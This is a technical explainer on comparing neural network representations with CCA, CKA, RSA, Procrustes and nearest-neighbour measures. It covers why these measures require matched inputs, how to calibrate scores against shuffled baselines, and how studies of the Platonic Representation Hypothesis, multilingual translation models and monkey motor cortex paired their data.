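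All of this assumes that the rows are in random order, but datasets on disk often aren't. Suppose the photographs and the satellite images each come in ten classes of 1,000, stored one class after another. Rows 1 to 1,000 might then pair cats with forests, and rows 1,001 to 2,000 dogs with car parks. If each network separates its own ten classes well, both layers contain the same direction in example space, high for the first thousand rows and low for the rest, whatever those rows depict. Each of the other classes gives a shared direction in the same way, so up to nine canonical correlations can be close to 1 (centring removes the tenth). If SVCCA keeps only those nine directions, it will report almost perfect similarity between two networks that have nothing in common except that their images were sorted by class. Shuffling each dataset separately beforehand prevents this.

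### Every input paired with every other

Pairing all n_X rows of one matrix with all n_Y rows of the other seems fairer, since no pairing is favoured, and it works with unequal counts. The cross-covariance between neuron j of X and neuron k of Y then averages x_aj × y_bk over every combination of a row a and a row b. This double sum factorises:

(x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ + …)(y₁ₖ + y₂ₖ + …) / (n_X n_Y)

Each bracket is the sum of a centred column, which is zero. So for any two networks, every entry of the cross-covariance is exactly zero, and so is every canonical correlation. The score is zero even when a network is compared with itself on the same inputs.

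Skipping the centring doesn't help. The brackets then contain the neurons' average activities, and the cross-covariance has a single nonzero singular value. The resulting "correlation" reflects only that both networks have nonzero average activity.

When the two sets are the same size, the all-pairs cross-covariance equals the average of the ordinary cross-covariance over every possible order of the rows. Positive and negative covariances from different orders cancel, so this average is zero. Canonical correlations are never negative, so they don't cancel, and averaging the scores over many orders gives the positive baseline derived above. Neither average contains information about how the two networks' responses are related.

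### The best-fitting order

Searching for the row order that makes the two layers look most alike can give a high score even when their neurons respond to different things, so a good fit does not show that the networks are similar. With one neuron per network, the best order sorts both columns, pairing the highest response in one with the highest in the other. Two neurons with the same histogram of responses then correlate perfectly, whatever they respond to. Even if one neuron's responses are normally distributed and the other's are uniformly distributed, the sorted columns correlate at about 0.98 in a large sample.

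With whole layers, the same order applies to every neuron, which makes a perfect fit harder. But if we pick any one neuron from each layer and order the inputs to maximize the correlation between them, the top canonical correlation is at least that high. If the two clouds of points have the same shape, more inputs make the problem worse. Suppose two unrelated layers of five neurons have activations that follow the same bell-shaped distribution. As the number of inputs grows, each point in one cloud has a closer counterpart in the other, so the best order pushes all five correlations towards 1, whereas with an arbitrary order they would fall towards 0.

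Much smaller searches also inflate scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) studies the common practice of comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the highest similarity. It proves that, for unrelated models, the expected maximum over M comparisons exceeds the average by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where σ measures how much the individual scores fluctuate. For two models of 32 layers, M is 1,024 and √(log M) is about 2.6. For all the possible orders of 10,000 inputs, √(log M) is about 287, so the bound no longer rules out any score.

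Researchers can correct for a search over layers by shuffling the inputs and repeating the search. This doesn't work for a search over row orders, because that search tries every order anyway, so the shuffled data give exactly the same maximum as the original. Optimal transport also looks for a best matching between two sets of points, but it uses how far apart the matched points are to compare the two distributions.

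### The row-shuffle test

You can test whether a similarity measure needs matched inputs by shuffling the rows of one activation matrix and recomputing the score. If any shuffle changes the score, the measure needs matched inputs. Otherwise, it depends only on each network's own collection of responses.

Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of transformations that similarity measures are often designed to ignore, including reordering, rotating and rescaling the neurons. All six act on the columns, and none reorders the rows. They also use a shared set of inputs to define measures that compare the networks' final outputs.

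Several popular alternatives to CCA also need matched inputs, even though they begin by comparing the inputs with one another within each network. Below, X and Y are centred, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Linear CKA starts from the tables K_X = XXᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ, whose entries are inner products between the responses to two inputs. It multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by ‖K_X‖‖K_Y‖. The same number can be written as

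CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The entry for cat and dog in one table is compared with the entry for cat and dog in the other, so the rows and columns of both tables must stand for the same inputs. XᵀY is also the cross-covariance that CCA uses, up to a factor of n.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, builds a table for each network of the distances between its representations of every pair of inputs, then correlates the ranks of the entries in the two tables. Entry (i, j) must refer to the same two inputs in both tables.

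Procrustes distance measures how far apart corresponding points remain after one cloud of points is rotated or reflected to bring it as close as possible to the other. If the matrices X and Y are each scaled so that their squared entries add up to 1, the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖² over all rotations and reflections Q is 2 − 2s, where s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. This sum lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a similarity score.

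Mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN) finds the k inputs closest to input i in each network and counts how many appear in both lists. The score is this count divided by k, averaged over all inputs. The lists identify inputs by their index, so mKNN also needs the inputs to be numbered the same way in both networks.

The four photographs from the background section are enough to try all of these. B is a rotated and enlarged copy of A once both are centred, so every measure equals 1 before any rows are swapped. The table gives the scores after swapping two rows of B.

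| Measure | Original order | Dog and truck swapped | Cat and dog swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| RSA with straight-line distances | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Procrustes similarity | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| mKNN with k = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every measure changes under at least one of the swaps, so all of them need matched inputs. Swapping dog and truck doesn't change CCA because that swap happens to map the plane spanned by B's neurons onto itself. Swapping cat and dog doesn't change mKNN because they are each other's nearest neighbours. An unchanged score after one shuffle therefore doesn't show that a measure can do without matched inputs.

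### A "principal subspace" that still needs the same inputs

*Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) describes each network by a single direction, called its P-vector, and measures the angle between the P-vectors of two networks. The P-vector is the top *left* singular vector of the activation matrix, so it has one entry per input. For the CIFAR-10 training images it has 50,000 entries, however many neurons the layer has. Both networks must therefore process the same images in the same order. The name "principal subspace of deep features" can wrongly suggest a direction in neuron space, which would exist independently of any particular list of inputs.

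The P-vector comparisons used the same images for both networks. Across eight combinations of architecture and training method on CIFAR-10, including classifiers, self-supervised networks and autoencoders (networks trained to reconstruct their input), the cosines between P-vectors were close to 1. Early in training, the angles to the finished networks' P-vectors were usually 70 to 80 degrees.

It is less clear what these cosines measure, because Liu and colleagues describe no centring step. Many networks produce only positive activations, and the top singular vector of an uncentred positive matrix mostly reflects average activity. Its entries are all positive, and two such vectors can point in similar directions even if the variation in their entries is unrelated. For example, two unrelated vectors whose entries have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 have a cosine of about 0.92.

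In the photograph example, the P-vectors of A and B have a cosine of 1 with centring and 0.96 without it. Swapping dog and truck in B reduces the centred cosine to 0 but the uncentred cosine only to 0.85.

Liu and colleagues considered whether the P-vectors might be constant. They plotted the values and found that they varied, which rules out identical entries but not variation around a large mean. But two nearly constant vectors could not be 70 or 80 degrees apart, so the large angles early in training suggest that the vectors were not both nearly constant at that stage. To see how much of the agreement depends on the individual images, one could centre the features, or shuffle the images for one network and check whether the cosine falls to about zero.

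### A claim that CCA needs no correspondence

Two papers on few-shot learning, in which a network learns a new classification task from a handful of examples, appear to contradict the need for matched inputs. Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021) write in an appendix to *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* that "CCA assumes no correspondence between the data points", and suggest that one could therefore compare every data point with every other when building the covariance matrix. *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2022) repeats both the claim and the suggestion.

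The claim is partly true, because reordering both matrices in the same way doesn't change the score. But the suggested all-pairs comparison would make the cross-covariance zero. The appendix discusses this when explaining how to compare different layers of a convolutional network, where it is tempting to ignore the correspondence because the layers' positions don't line up.

A mistaken remark in an appendix doesn't necessarily affect the experiments. That depends on which inputs the experiments used. The papers compare two approaches to few-shot learning. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) trains a network so that it can adapt to a new task in a few more training steps. Transfer learning trains an ordinary classifier on all the available classes, then fits a new final layer for each task. The papers argue that the two approaches perform equally well when the tasks in a benchmark are very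 similar.

To measure how similar the tasks are, the 2021 paper runs one fixed network on images from two different tasks and calculates the distance between the two activation matrices. It uses SVCCA, PWCCA, linear CKA and Procrustes distance, and averages over many pairs of tasks. By this description, the neurons match because there is only one network, but the inputs don't. All four measures fail the row-shuffle test, so the arbitrary pairing of inputs should have produced substantial distances even for very similar tasks.

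Miranda and colleagues instead report distances of zero, to within about two ten-millionths, for all four measures. They got this result with two trained networks and with one that had random weights, and concluded that the popular MiniImagenet benchmark has no diversity. But a CKA distance of zero requires the two tables of similarities between inputs to be identical up to scale, and unrelated images would not achieve that to six decimal places. Several of the reported distances are also slightly negative, as expected from rounding errors when a matrix is compared with itself. The most likely explanation, though only an inference from the published numbers, is that the code fed the same images to both sides of the comparison, which would give a distance of zero for any benchmark.

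The 2022 paper measures diversity with a different method, Task2Vec. It describes each task by a list of numbers, one for each weight of a fixed network, which indicate how much each weight matters for that task. The weights are the same for every task, so the entries of two lists correspond and the images don't have to match. With this method, the average distances between tasks in MiniImagenet and a second benchmark were between about 0.06 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Miranda and colleagues call low diversity.

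Both papers also use the four measures to compare a MAML network with a transfer-learning network, and these results are more reliable. The 2022 paper compares the two networks' activations for a given batch of tasks, which implies, though the paper doesn't state it, that both networks processed the same images. The distances increased with depth and then dropped at the final layer, so the networks made similar predictions from different internal features. The all-pairs method can't have produced these distances, because it would have given a CCA distance of exactly 1 at every layer.

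Selecting rows at random can break the matching by accident. If every image position counts as a row, 16 images of 84 × 84 pixels can produce 112,896 rows for a layer of only 64 channels. In the appendices, Miranda and colleagues recommend keeping about 20 rows per channel, which would be 1,280 rows here. Anyone who picks these rows at random has to use the same ones for both networks.

### The shuffled baseline as a zero point

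The score from unmatched inputs can't be used to compare networks, but it is a useful baseline when the inputs do match, because it is what the same two matrices would score by chance. Gröger and colleagues turn this baseline into a general correction.

1. Compute the score s with the true pairing.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including the true one, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ.
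4. For a measure whose maximum is 1, report the calibrated score

s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

A perfect score stays at 1, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0. If the pairing is meaningless, the calibrated score exceeds 0 at most 5% of the time. The p-value is the share of scores, including the true one, that are at least as high as the true one.

In the MNIST tutorial, with the random baseline of 0.19 as an approximate threshold, the two networks' mean correlation falls from 0.41 to 0.22/0.81, or about 0.27. SVCCA with 20 directions goes from 0.73 to about 0.72. The two summaries still disagree after calibration because they measure different things, but zero now means the same for both.

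The guarantee requires the rows to be interchangeable when the networks are unrelated. Neighbouring positions in an image are not interchangeable because they look alike, so if positions count as rows, researchers should shuffle whole images and keep the positions within each image together. In a search over layers, they must apply the same new order to all layers of a model in each shuffle, then compare the maximum score from the original data with the maxima from the shuffled data. Gröger and colleagues show with artificial data that correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result.

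How high the baseline is depends on the measure. For independent layers of widths d_x and d_y whose neurons are uncorrelated and have variance 1, Gröger and colleagues prove that the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix add up to

d_x d_y/(n − 1)

on average. This is not yet a similarity score. Dividing it by the number of canonical correlations gives the mean squared correlation derived above. CKA divides it by the sizes of the two layers' own covariance matrices, which are about √d_x and √d_y when there are many more inputs than neurons. Its baseline is then roughly √(d_x d_y)/(n − 1).

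Real neurons are correlated, and for them the averaging argument from the start of this section gives an exact result. The average linear CKA over all shuffles is

√(D_X D_Y)/(n − 1)

where D_X is the effective number of dimensions of X, namely the square of its total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along its principal directions. It equals the number of neurons if the variance is spread evenly, and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. Layers A and B each have an effective dimension of about 1.47, so with four photographs their average shuffled CKA is 1.47/3, or 0.49.

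Gröger and colleagues note that CCA-based scores do not follow the d/n pattern of CKA. This is compatible with p₂/(n − 1) because that formula gives the mean of the *squared* correlations, while the plain mean grows more like the square root of width when the layers are narrow. In their experiments, the plain mean peaked when the width roughly equaled the number of inputs, then declined. The decline probably comes from averaging over all neurons, since at most n − 1 correlations can be nonzero however wide the layers are.

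For mKNN, the width of the layers doesn't matter. If the networks are unrelated, an input's k neighbours in one network are a random selection from the n − 1 other inputs as far as the other network is concerned. The two lists share k²/(n − 1) members on average, and dividing by k gives a baseline of

k/(n − 1)

With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01. For RSA the average over all shuffles is zero, because each distance lands equally often in every position of the table and the correlation subtracts the table's mean. RSA is still unusable on unmatched inputs, but the zero baseline makes the failure easier to notice.

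Width can also inflate scores when two networks have something in common. Gröger and colleagues consider two layers that share a fixed proportion of their signal, so that linear CKA would be, for example, 0.25 with unlimited inputs. If the layers get wider while the number of inputs stays fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1.

### Which claims of convergence survived

These corrections matter for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared model of reality, even if one model learned from images and the other from text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rise with the language model's capability. But more capable models also tend to be wider and have more layers, and both raise the chance baseline.

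Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images paired with text. They took the best score over all layers, as Huh and colleagues had done, and then applied their own calibration. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. The Procrustes figures come from only 48 pairs of models.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
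|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The upward trend in CKA and Procrustes similarity was therefore largely due to model size, although a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. Unbiased CKA already corrects for small samples, so its trend probably disappeared mainly because the calibration also accounts for the search over layers.

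All 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than shuffled data, at the 5% level, on both CKA and mKNN. Gröger and colleagues did not find convincing evidence that similarity measured over all distances increases as models improve, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours did increase.

The networks showed almost no agreement beyond chance, however, about exactly how close those neighbours are. A version of CKA that gives weight only to very small distances had raw scores near 1.0, but calibrating for chance reduced them to about zero. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

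In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues accept the calibration but dispute this interpretation. They point out that mKNN, unlike CKA, uses only nearby inputs and records which inputs are neighbours but not how far apart they are. Either difference could explain why mKNN's trend survived.

To separate the two, they needed a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores exact distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. Their score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. In a randomly relabelled tree, any given pair of inputs has a 2/n chance of being linked, so the shuffled baseline is about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs. They also made stricter versions of this score and of mKNN, in which a shared link or neighbour counts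 for less if its length differs between the two networks.

After calibration, the overlap between the trees generally increased with model capability, as mKNN did. When You and colleagues required the distances to agree more strictly, alignment weakened for both the trees and the neighbourhoods, and so did its trend with capability. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and across the whole dataset, but much less on the distances between them.

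The second half of that conclusion fits what Gröger and colleagues found about local distances. The first half depends on how much a minimum spanning tree reflects global structure. The tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. Two networks that matched only in their nearest neighbours would therefore share a large part of their trees. Counting only the remaining, longer links would be a stronger test of whether the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

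## Matching different inputs by translation, caption, condition or class

CCA only requires that row i of one matrix correspond to row i of the other, so the two rows can come from different inputs. Hotelling, for example, correlated the test results of mother rats with those of their daughters, pairing each mother with a particular daughter. A researcher can likewise apply CCA to English sentences paired with their Turkish translations, or to photographs paired with their captions.

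The choice of pairing does change what the score means. Let z stand for whatever two paired inputs have in common, such as the meaning of a sentence. A neuron's response to an input then has two parts: its average response over all inputs that share z, written m_X(z), and a remainder that depends on the particular input. If the remainders in the two networks are unrelated once z is fixed, they drop out of the cross-covariance on average, which leaves

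C_XY = cov(m_X(z), m_Y(z))

The within-layer covariances still contain both parts, so anything the paired inputs don't share lowers the correlation. Suppose half the variance in a neuron's responses comes from the meaning of a sentence and half from its wording. If we compare the neuron with an exact copy over translated pairs, the correlation is 0.5. A low score can therefore mean that two networks differ, or just that the paired inputs have little in common.

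### Translated sentences

Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, applied SVCCA to a single translation model covering 103 languages. As far as they knew, every earlier SVCCA study had used the same data on both sides. They instead matched sentences by translation, using nearly 3,000 sentences available in all the languages, so row i represented the same sentence in, say, Turkish in one matrix and Uzbek in the other.

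The model produces one vector per token, and a sentence and its translation usually differ in token count and word order. Kudugunta and colleagues therefore averaged the token vectors of each sentence before running SVCCA. Multiplying the averages for a sentence and its translation gives the same result as multiplying every token vector in one by every token vector in the other and averaging the products. Kudugunta and colleagues say this amounts to assuming that a token is equally likely to correspond to any token in the translation. An all-pairs comparison over a whole dataset always gives zero, but here the pairs come only from within a sentence and its translation. The averages still vary from sentence to sentence, so SVCCA can correlate them.

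Pooling preserves mostly the overall content of the sentence and blurs word order and the roles of individual words. Centring subtracts the column means of each language's matrix separately, which deletes any constant offset that marks a sentence as Turkish. Two languages could therefore occupy separate regions of the model's neuron space and still get a perfect score.

Kudugunta and colleagues used the scores to map the languages, which clustered by family and by branch within each family. Serbian and Croatian were each other's nearest neighbours even in the embeddings, the model's first layer, although they share no vocabulary pieces because Serbian was written in Cyrillic script and Croatian in Roman. When the model translated into English, its representations of the source languages became more similar with each layer of the encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, but were still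 far from perfectly aligned in the top layer.

The clusters are better evidence than the absolute scores. With 3,000 sentences, unrelated layers would have a mean squared correlation of about 0.17 if SVCCA kept, for example, 500 directions per language. That baseline would be the same for every pair of languages, so it could not create clusters by language family.

Pooling can also affect the conclusions. When the model translates out of English, the source sentence is the same for every target language, apart from a marker for that language. With pooled sentences, the English representations diverged by target language towards the top of the encoder. When Kudugunta and colleagues used individual tokens as rows, the trend was similar in the lower layers, but the top layer showed no such divergence. They suspect an artefact of the token-level method. However, the English tokens do match across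 target languages in this case, so the top layer may have kept information about individual words that pooling discards.

Later work has kept the averaging step. *Towards a Deep Understanding of Multilingual End-to-End Speech Translation* (2023) averages over time steps, again because sequences in different languages don't align. *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder* (2024) also averages over tokens, but it describes scoring each pair of sentences separately and then averaging the scores, so that other sentences don't affect that pair's score.

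With a single sentence per language, there is only one row of data, so nothing can be correlated across sentences. The calculation can only work if it treats the coordinates of the two vectors as datapoints. The score is then a correlation across neurons, which is a different measurement under the same name. It is legitimate within one model but meaningless between two separately trained models, however good the translations are.

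### Images and captions

A vision model and a language model can't process the same input. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) matched their inputs using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. They ran the images through vision models and the captions through language models, then built a table of similarities for each model. Entry (i, j) compares images i and j in a vision model's table, and captions i and j in a language model's table. Their main score was mKNN with k = 10, taken from the best-matching pair of layers.

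As in the translation studies, they averaged the token vectors of each caption. Using only the last token gave no strong signal. They also tried SVCCA, which relies on the same pairing. CCA without truncation would have been useless with so few pairs, because a language layer with 1,023 or more independent neurons forces every correlation to 1.

Pairing an image with its caption keeps only the information that both convey. A caption that names a church leaves out the weather and the camera angle, and it may mention a date that the picture doesn't show. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in an image. They expected the amount of shared information to limit alignment, and tested this on images with very detailed captions. They used a language model to summarise each caption at several lengths, and found that longer captions gave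 higher alignment. The images and vision models stayed the same, so part of the score depended on the choice of caption.

The highest scores on the Wikipedia pairs were about 0.16, where the maximum is 1 and unrelated models would score about 0.01. Calibration has since confirmed that this agreement exceeds chance, but Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means poor alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

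In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) make poor alignment look more likely, at least for fine detail. They kept the 1,024 pairs as queries but searched much larger collections for each one's nearest neighbours.

| Pairs searched | mKNN, k = 10 | mKNN, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be the same in both models because there are few other cars. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car photographed in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car, so the models disagree even though both neighbours are reasonable.

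A score of 0.008 is still over 10,000 times the chance level for 15 million pairs. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so beating chance is not enough to show convergence. They also ran the same test on pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, and agreement remained stable. I find this control persuasive because it shows that a larger collection doesn't automatically lower the score.

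When they kept k at 1% of the collection's size as the collection grew, the agreement between images and text also held up. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original test measured agreement about broad categories. Koepke and colleagues therefore think the "local" agreement that survived calibration in Gröger and colleagues' study was fairly coarse.

The one-to-one pairing is also artificial, since an image has many valid descriptions and a caption can fit many images. When Koepke and colleagues allowed several valid matches, mKNN agreement fell. Richer captions had raised the scores in Huh and colleagues' test, but they did not produce fine-grained agreement.

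### Repeated experimental conditions

Neuroscientists who record from living brains can match their recordings by experimental condition. They can't match neurons, because an implanted electrode picks up different cells from one month to the next, and they can't match inputs exactly, because an animal never repeats a movement perfectly.

Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, trained monkeys to reach from a central point to one of several surrounding targets, usually eight, and recorded from their brains for up to two years. Each row of the activation matrix is one moment in one reach, for example 90 milliseconds after the hand starts moving towards the upper right. To match the rows across days, they selected the same number of reaches to each target, cut the same time window from each reach, and sorted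 the rows by target and time.

For the primary motor cortex, they reduced each day's recording to its top ten principal components and computed canonical correlations between days. This is essentially SVCCA with a fixed number of directions instead of the 99% rule.

The pairing preserves the activity typical of each moment in a reach to a given target, but loses the differences between individual reaches, because the third leftward reach on Monday has no special connection to the third on Friday. The correlations would therefore fall below 1 even if the brain were perfectly stable. Gallego and colleagues estimated this ceiling by splitting a single day's reaches into two sets, matching them by target and time, and computing the same correlations between the sets.

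They then divided the average of the top four correlations between days by the same average within a day. For one monkey's motor cortex, the ratio was 0.93. When they skipped CCA and correlated each component on one day with the same-numbered component on another, it was 0.38. Averaging only the top four correlations inflates both the raw between-day scores and the within-day ceiling. Translation and caption studies could estimate their own ceilings using two paraphrases of each sentence or two captions for each image.

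*Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (Safaie, Chang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to different animals. Across 126 pairs of recording sessions from three monkeys, the correlations between animals were nearly as high as those within one animal. A second task had no ready-made conditions to match because the targets appeared at random places. Safaie and colleagues created conditions by pairing reaches with similar starting points and directions, which gave up to 29 kinds of reach. Shuffling these conditions lowered the correlations.

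Such scores may reflect the task more than the brain. If two monkeys make the same smooth movements, any neurons that follow the movement will be correlated. Gallego and colleagues simulated neurons that responded only to the direction and speed of the hand. These aligned less well than the real recordings, but they did align to some degree, so part of the score comes from the matched movements themselves. Safaie and colleagues trained pairs of artificial networks to produce the same reaches while penalising the canonical correlations between them. The networks learned the reaches and their correlations fell, so similar behaviour does not guarantee a high score.

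Safaie and colleagues also averaged each neuron's activity over the whole reach before running CCA. The clusters of reaches to each target lined up well across animals. But when they applied the same alignment to the moment-to-moment activity, the correlations were much lower than those from aligning the full time course. A similar arrangement of conditions is therefore weak evidence that the activity within each condition is similar.

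When there are few conditions, the alignment needs the time course of the activity. *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons* pairs trials in which monkeys handled one of four objects with trials in which they watched the same action, and aligns three dimensions of activity. A good alignment suggests that the four objects are related to one another in the same way during action and observation. With only one average per object, the four centred averages would span at most three dimensions, and any two sets that spanned all three would align perfectly.

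### Class averages

Researchers can use averages like these when two image datasets share the same labels. Suppose one network has processed photographs of ten kinds of animal and another has processed drawings of the same ten kinds. No photograph corresponds to a particular drawing, but the classes match. Averaging each neuron's responses within each class gives one matrix per network, with ten matched rows. The averages preserve how the classes are arranged relative to one another but discard all variation within a class.

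With ten classes, CCA can't measure how similar two networks are. Centring leaves nine dimensions, and two ordinary layers of 64 neurons will almost certainly both fill them, so all nine canonical correlations are 1. PWCCA is a weighted average of these correlations, so it is also 1. Software that divides their sum by the number of neurons would give 9/64, or 0.14, for every pair of networks.

Pairing cats with horses and dogs with frogs would give the same scores. The shuffled baseline shows this failure because every shuffle scores 1, so the threshold τ is 1 and the calibrated score is 0/0. SVCCA may reduce the problem by dropping weak directions, but if it keeps six directions in each layer, at least 6 + 6 − 9 = 3 correlations must still equal 1.

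Adding classes reduces the problem slowly. Even with 100 classes and 64 neurons per layer, at least 64 + 64 − 99 = 29 correlations equal 1, whatever the networks compute. The table also gives the average result for unrelated layers, calculated with the baseline formula for shuffled rows.

| Classes | Neurons per layer | Forced to 1 | Mean squared correlation if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 9 of 9 | 1 |
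| 100 | 64 | 29 of 64 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 64 | none | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 512 | 25 of 512 | 0.51 |

Linear CKA and RSA are better suited to class averages because they depend on how far apart the classes are. But ten classes give only 45 distances to compare, and the chance level of CKA is high. If each set of averages has an effective dimension of 5, shuffling the classes gives an average CKA of 5/9, or 0.56. Both measures also fail if both networks place all ten averages equally far apart, because every order of the classes then gives a CKA of 1 and RSA has no differences in distance to correlate.

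To get more rows, a researcher could skip the averaging and pair individual examples at random within each class. With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 drawings in each of ten classes, this gives 10,000 rows, and no correlations are forced to 1. But the shared z is only the label. How one cat photograph differs from the average cat photograph is unrelated to how a randomly chosen cat drawing differs from the average cat drawing. On average, the cross-covariance therefore depends only on the class averages, and at most nine correlations can rise well above chance.

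Suppose both networks have 64 neurons and separate the ten classes perfectly, meaning that for any choice of one value per class, some weighted sum of neurons equals that value on every image in the class. Nine correlations are then 1 and the other 55 are at chance level, around 0.06 on average, so the mean of all 64 is about 0.2. Two identical networks would get this score, and so would two that organise the images within each class completely differently.

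As with the photographs and satellite images sorted by class, the nine high correlations show only that both layers separate their classes. That separation can be measured by correlating each layer directly with the labels. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* applies CCA in this way to speech models, comparing a layer's representations with the identity of the spoken word or speech sound. The method needs only one network at a time, and the paper presents the result as a measure of label information.

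If the two datasets have different labels, they cannot be paired by class. Ten kinds of animal and ten kinds of vehicle can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, and the labels provide no basis for choosing one. Using only the labels that both datasets share, or merging labels into broader shared categories, leaves fewer rows, which makes the forced correlations worse. A researcher could try to infer a matching from the geometry of the two sets of activations, but that requires different methods and assumptions.

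## Networks trained on different data but compared on the same inputs

Networks of the same kind can usually process the same inputs, even if they were trained on different data. A classifier trained on animal photographs will produce activations for a satellite image, provided the image has the right size and colour channels. A researcher can therefore show the same pictures to an animal classifier and a satellite classifier, and use CCA, SVCCA or PWCCA in the usual way. When two networks can't process the same input, translations, captions or class averages can be used instead.

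### Training data and probe data

A network's training data shape its weights, and so the function f that maps inputs to activations. The researcher uses the probe set X only after training, to record the activation matrix f(X). Klabunde and colleagues define representational similarity measures on two such matrices, from different models but the same X. The definition doesn't restrict how either model was trained, so the training data can differ.

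| Training data | Probe data | Rows matched? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Yes | Two seeds on one test set |
| Different | Same | Yes | Animal and satellite classifiers, both on satellite images |
| Same | Different | No | Two seeds, each on its own half of a test set |
| Different | Different | No | Animal and satellite classifiers, each on its own test set |

An evaluation script that loads each network's own test set will therefore turn a valid comparison into an invalid one.

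If the two networks need different image preparation, such as resizing or brightness adjustment, the rows still match because row i comes from the same picture in both matrices. Random cropping or mirroring is riskier, especially if each image position is a separate row. The number of classes each network learned doesn't matter, because CCA can compare layers of different widths.

### Three early designs

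The simplest way to change the training data is to keep the images and change the labels. Morcos and colleagues (2018) trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, and five more of the same architecture with a single set of randomly permuted labels. The permuted labels were unrelated to the images, so the second group could only memorise them. Both groups reached almost zero loss on the training images. Morcos and colleagues then ran all ten networks on those images and computed PWCCA distances (1 minus the similarity) at each layer, for pairs within each group and pairs across the groups.

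In the early layers, all pairs of networks were about equally similar. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. Identical training data don't guarantee similar layers either, since two memorising networks that had learned the same labels for the same pictures were no more alike than a memorising network and one trained on true labels.

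At the softmax layer, which turns a network's final scores into class probabilities, the similarity between networks depended on the probe set. On the training images, the networks within each group had nearly identical outputs because they had all learned the same labels. On test images, only the networks trained on true labels had similar outputs. A researcher who looked only at the training images would have wrongly concluded that the memorising networks had learned the same function.

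PWCCA's failure to identify corresponding layers in image classifiers matters less here, because this experiment always compares a layer with the same layer in the other network. PWCCA also did well on the ReSi benchmark's random-label test.

Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, trained networks on tasks that differed only in one number, x′. The networks solved Poisson's equation, which relates an electric potential to the charge that produces it. Each network took the coordinates of a point in a square and returned the potential there. The potential was fixed at zero on the square's edges, and the charge was concentrated around the point (x′, 0). For each value of x′, they trained networks from four seeds. All the networks were trained on points from the same square, so one probe set drawn from it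 was equally suitable for all of them.

They used SVCCA but added up the correlations instead of averaging them. Most of the correlations were close to 1 or close to 0, so the sum roughly counts the dimensions that two layers share. Comparing a layer with itself gives the number of dimensions it uses. Let ρ₀ be the average similarity between networks trained on the same problem from different seeds, and ρ_Δ the average between networks whose charges are a distance Δ apart. A layer's specificity is then the average over all distances of

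|ρ₀ − ρ_Δ| / ρ₀

For example, if two seeds share 17 dimensions on the same problem but 12 on different problems, the specificity is (17 − 12)/17, or about 0.29. A layer that doesn't depend on the problem has a specificity of 0.

In networks with 20 neurons per layer, the first two of the four hidden layers were general, and the third and fourth were progressively more specific. In these last two layers, even networks trained on the same problem differed in about 15% of their dimensions. Dividing by ρ₀ rather than by the layer's similarity to itself keeps this variation between seeds from being counted as an effect of the task.

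The pattern depended on network width. The third layer was highly specific in narrow networks and quite general in medium ones. In very wide networks, the second and third layers seemed to become more specific again.

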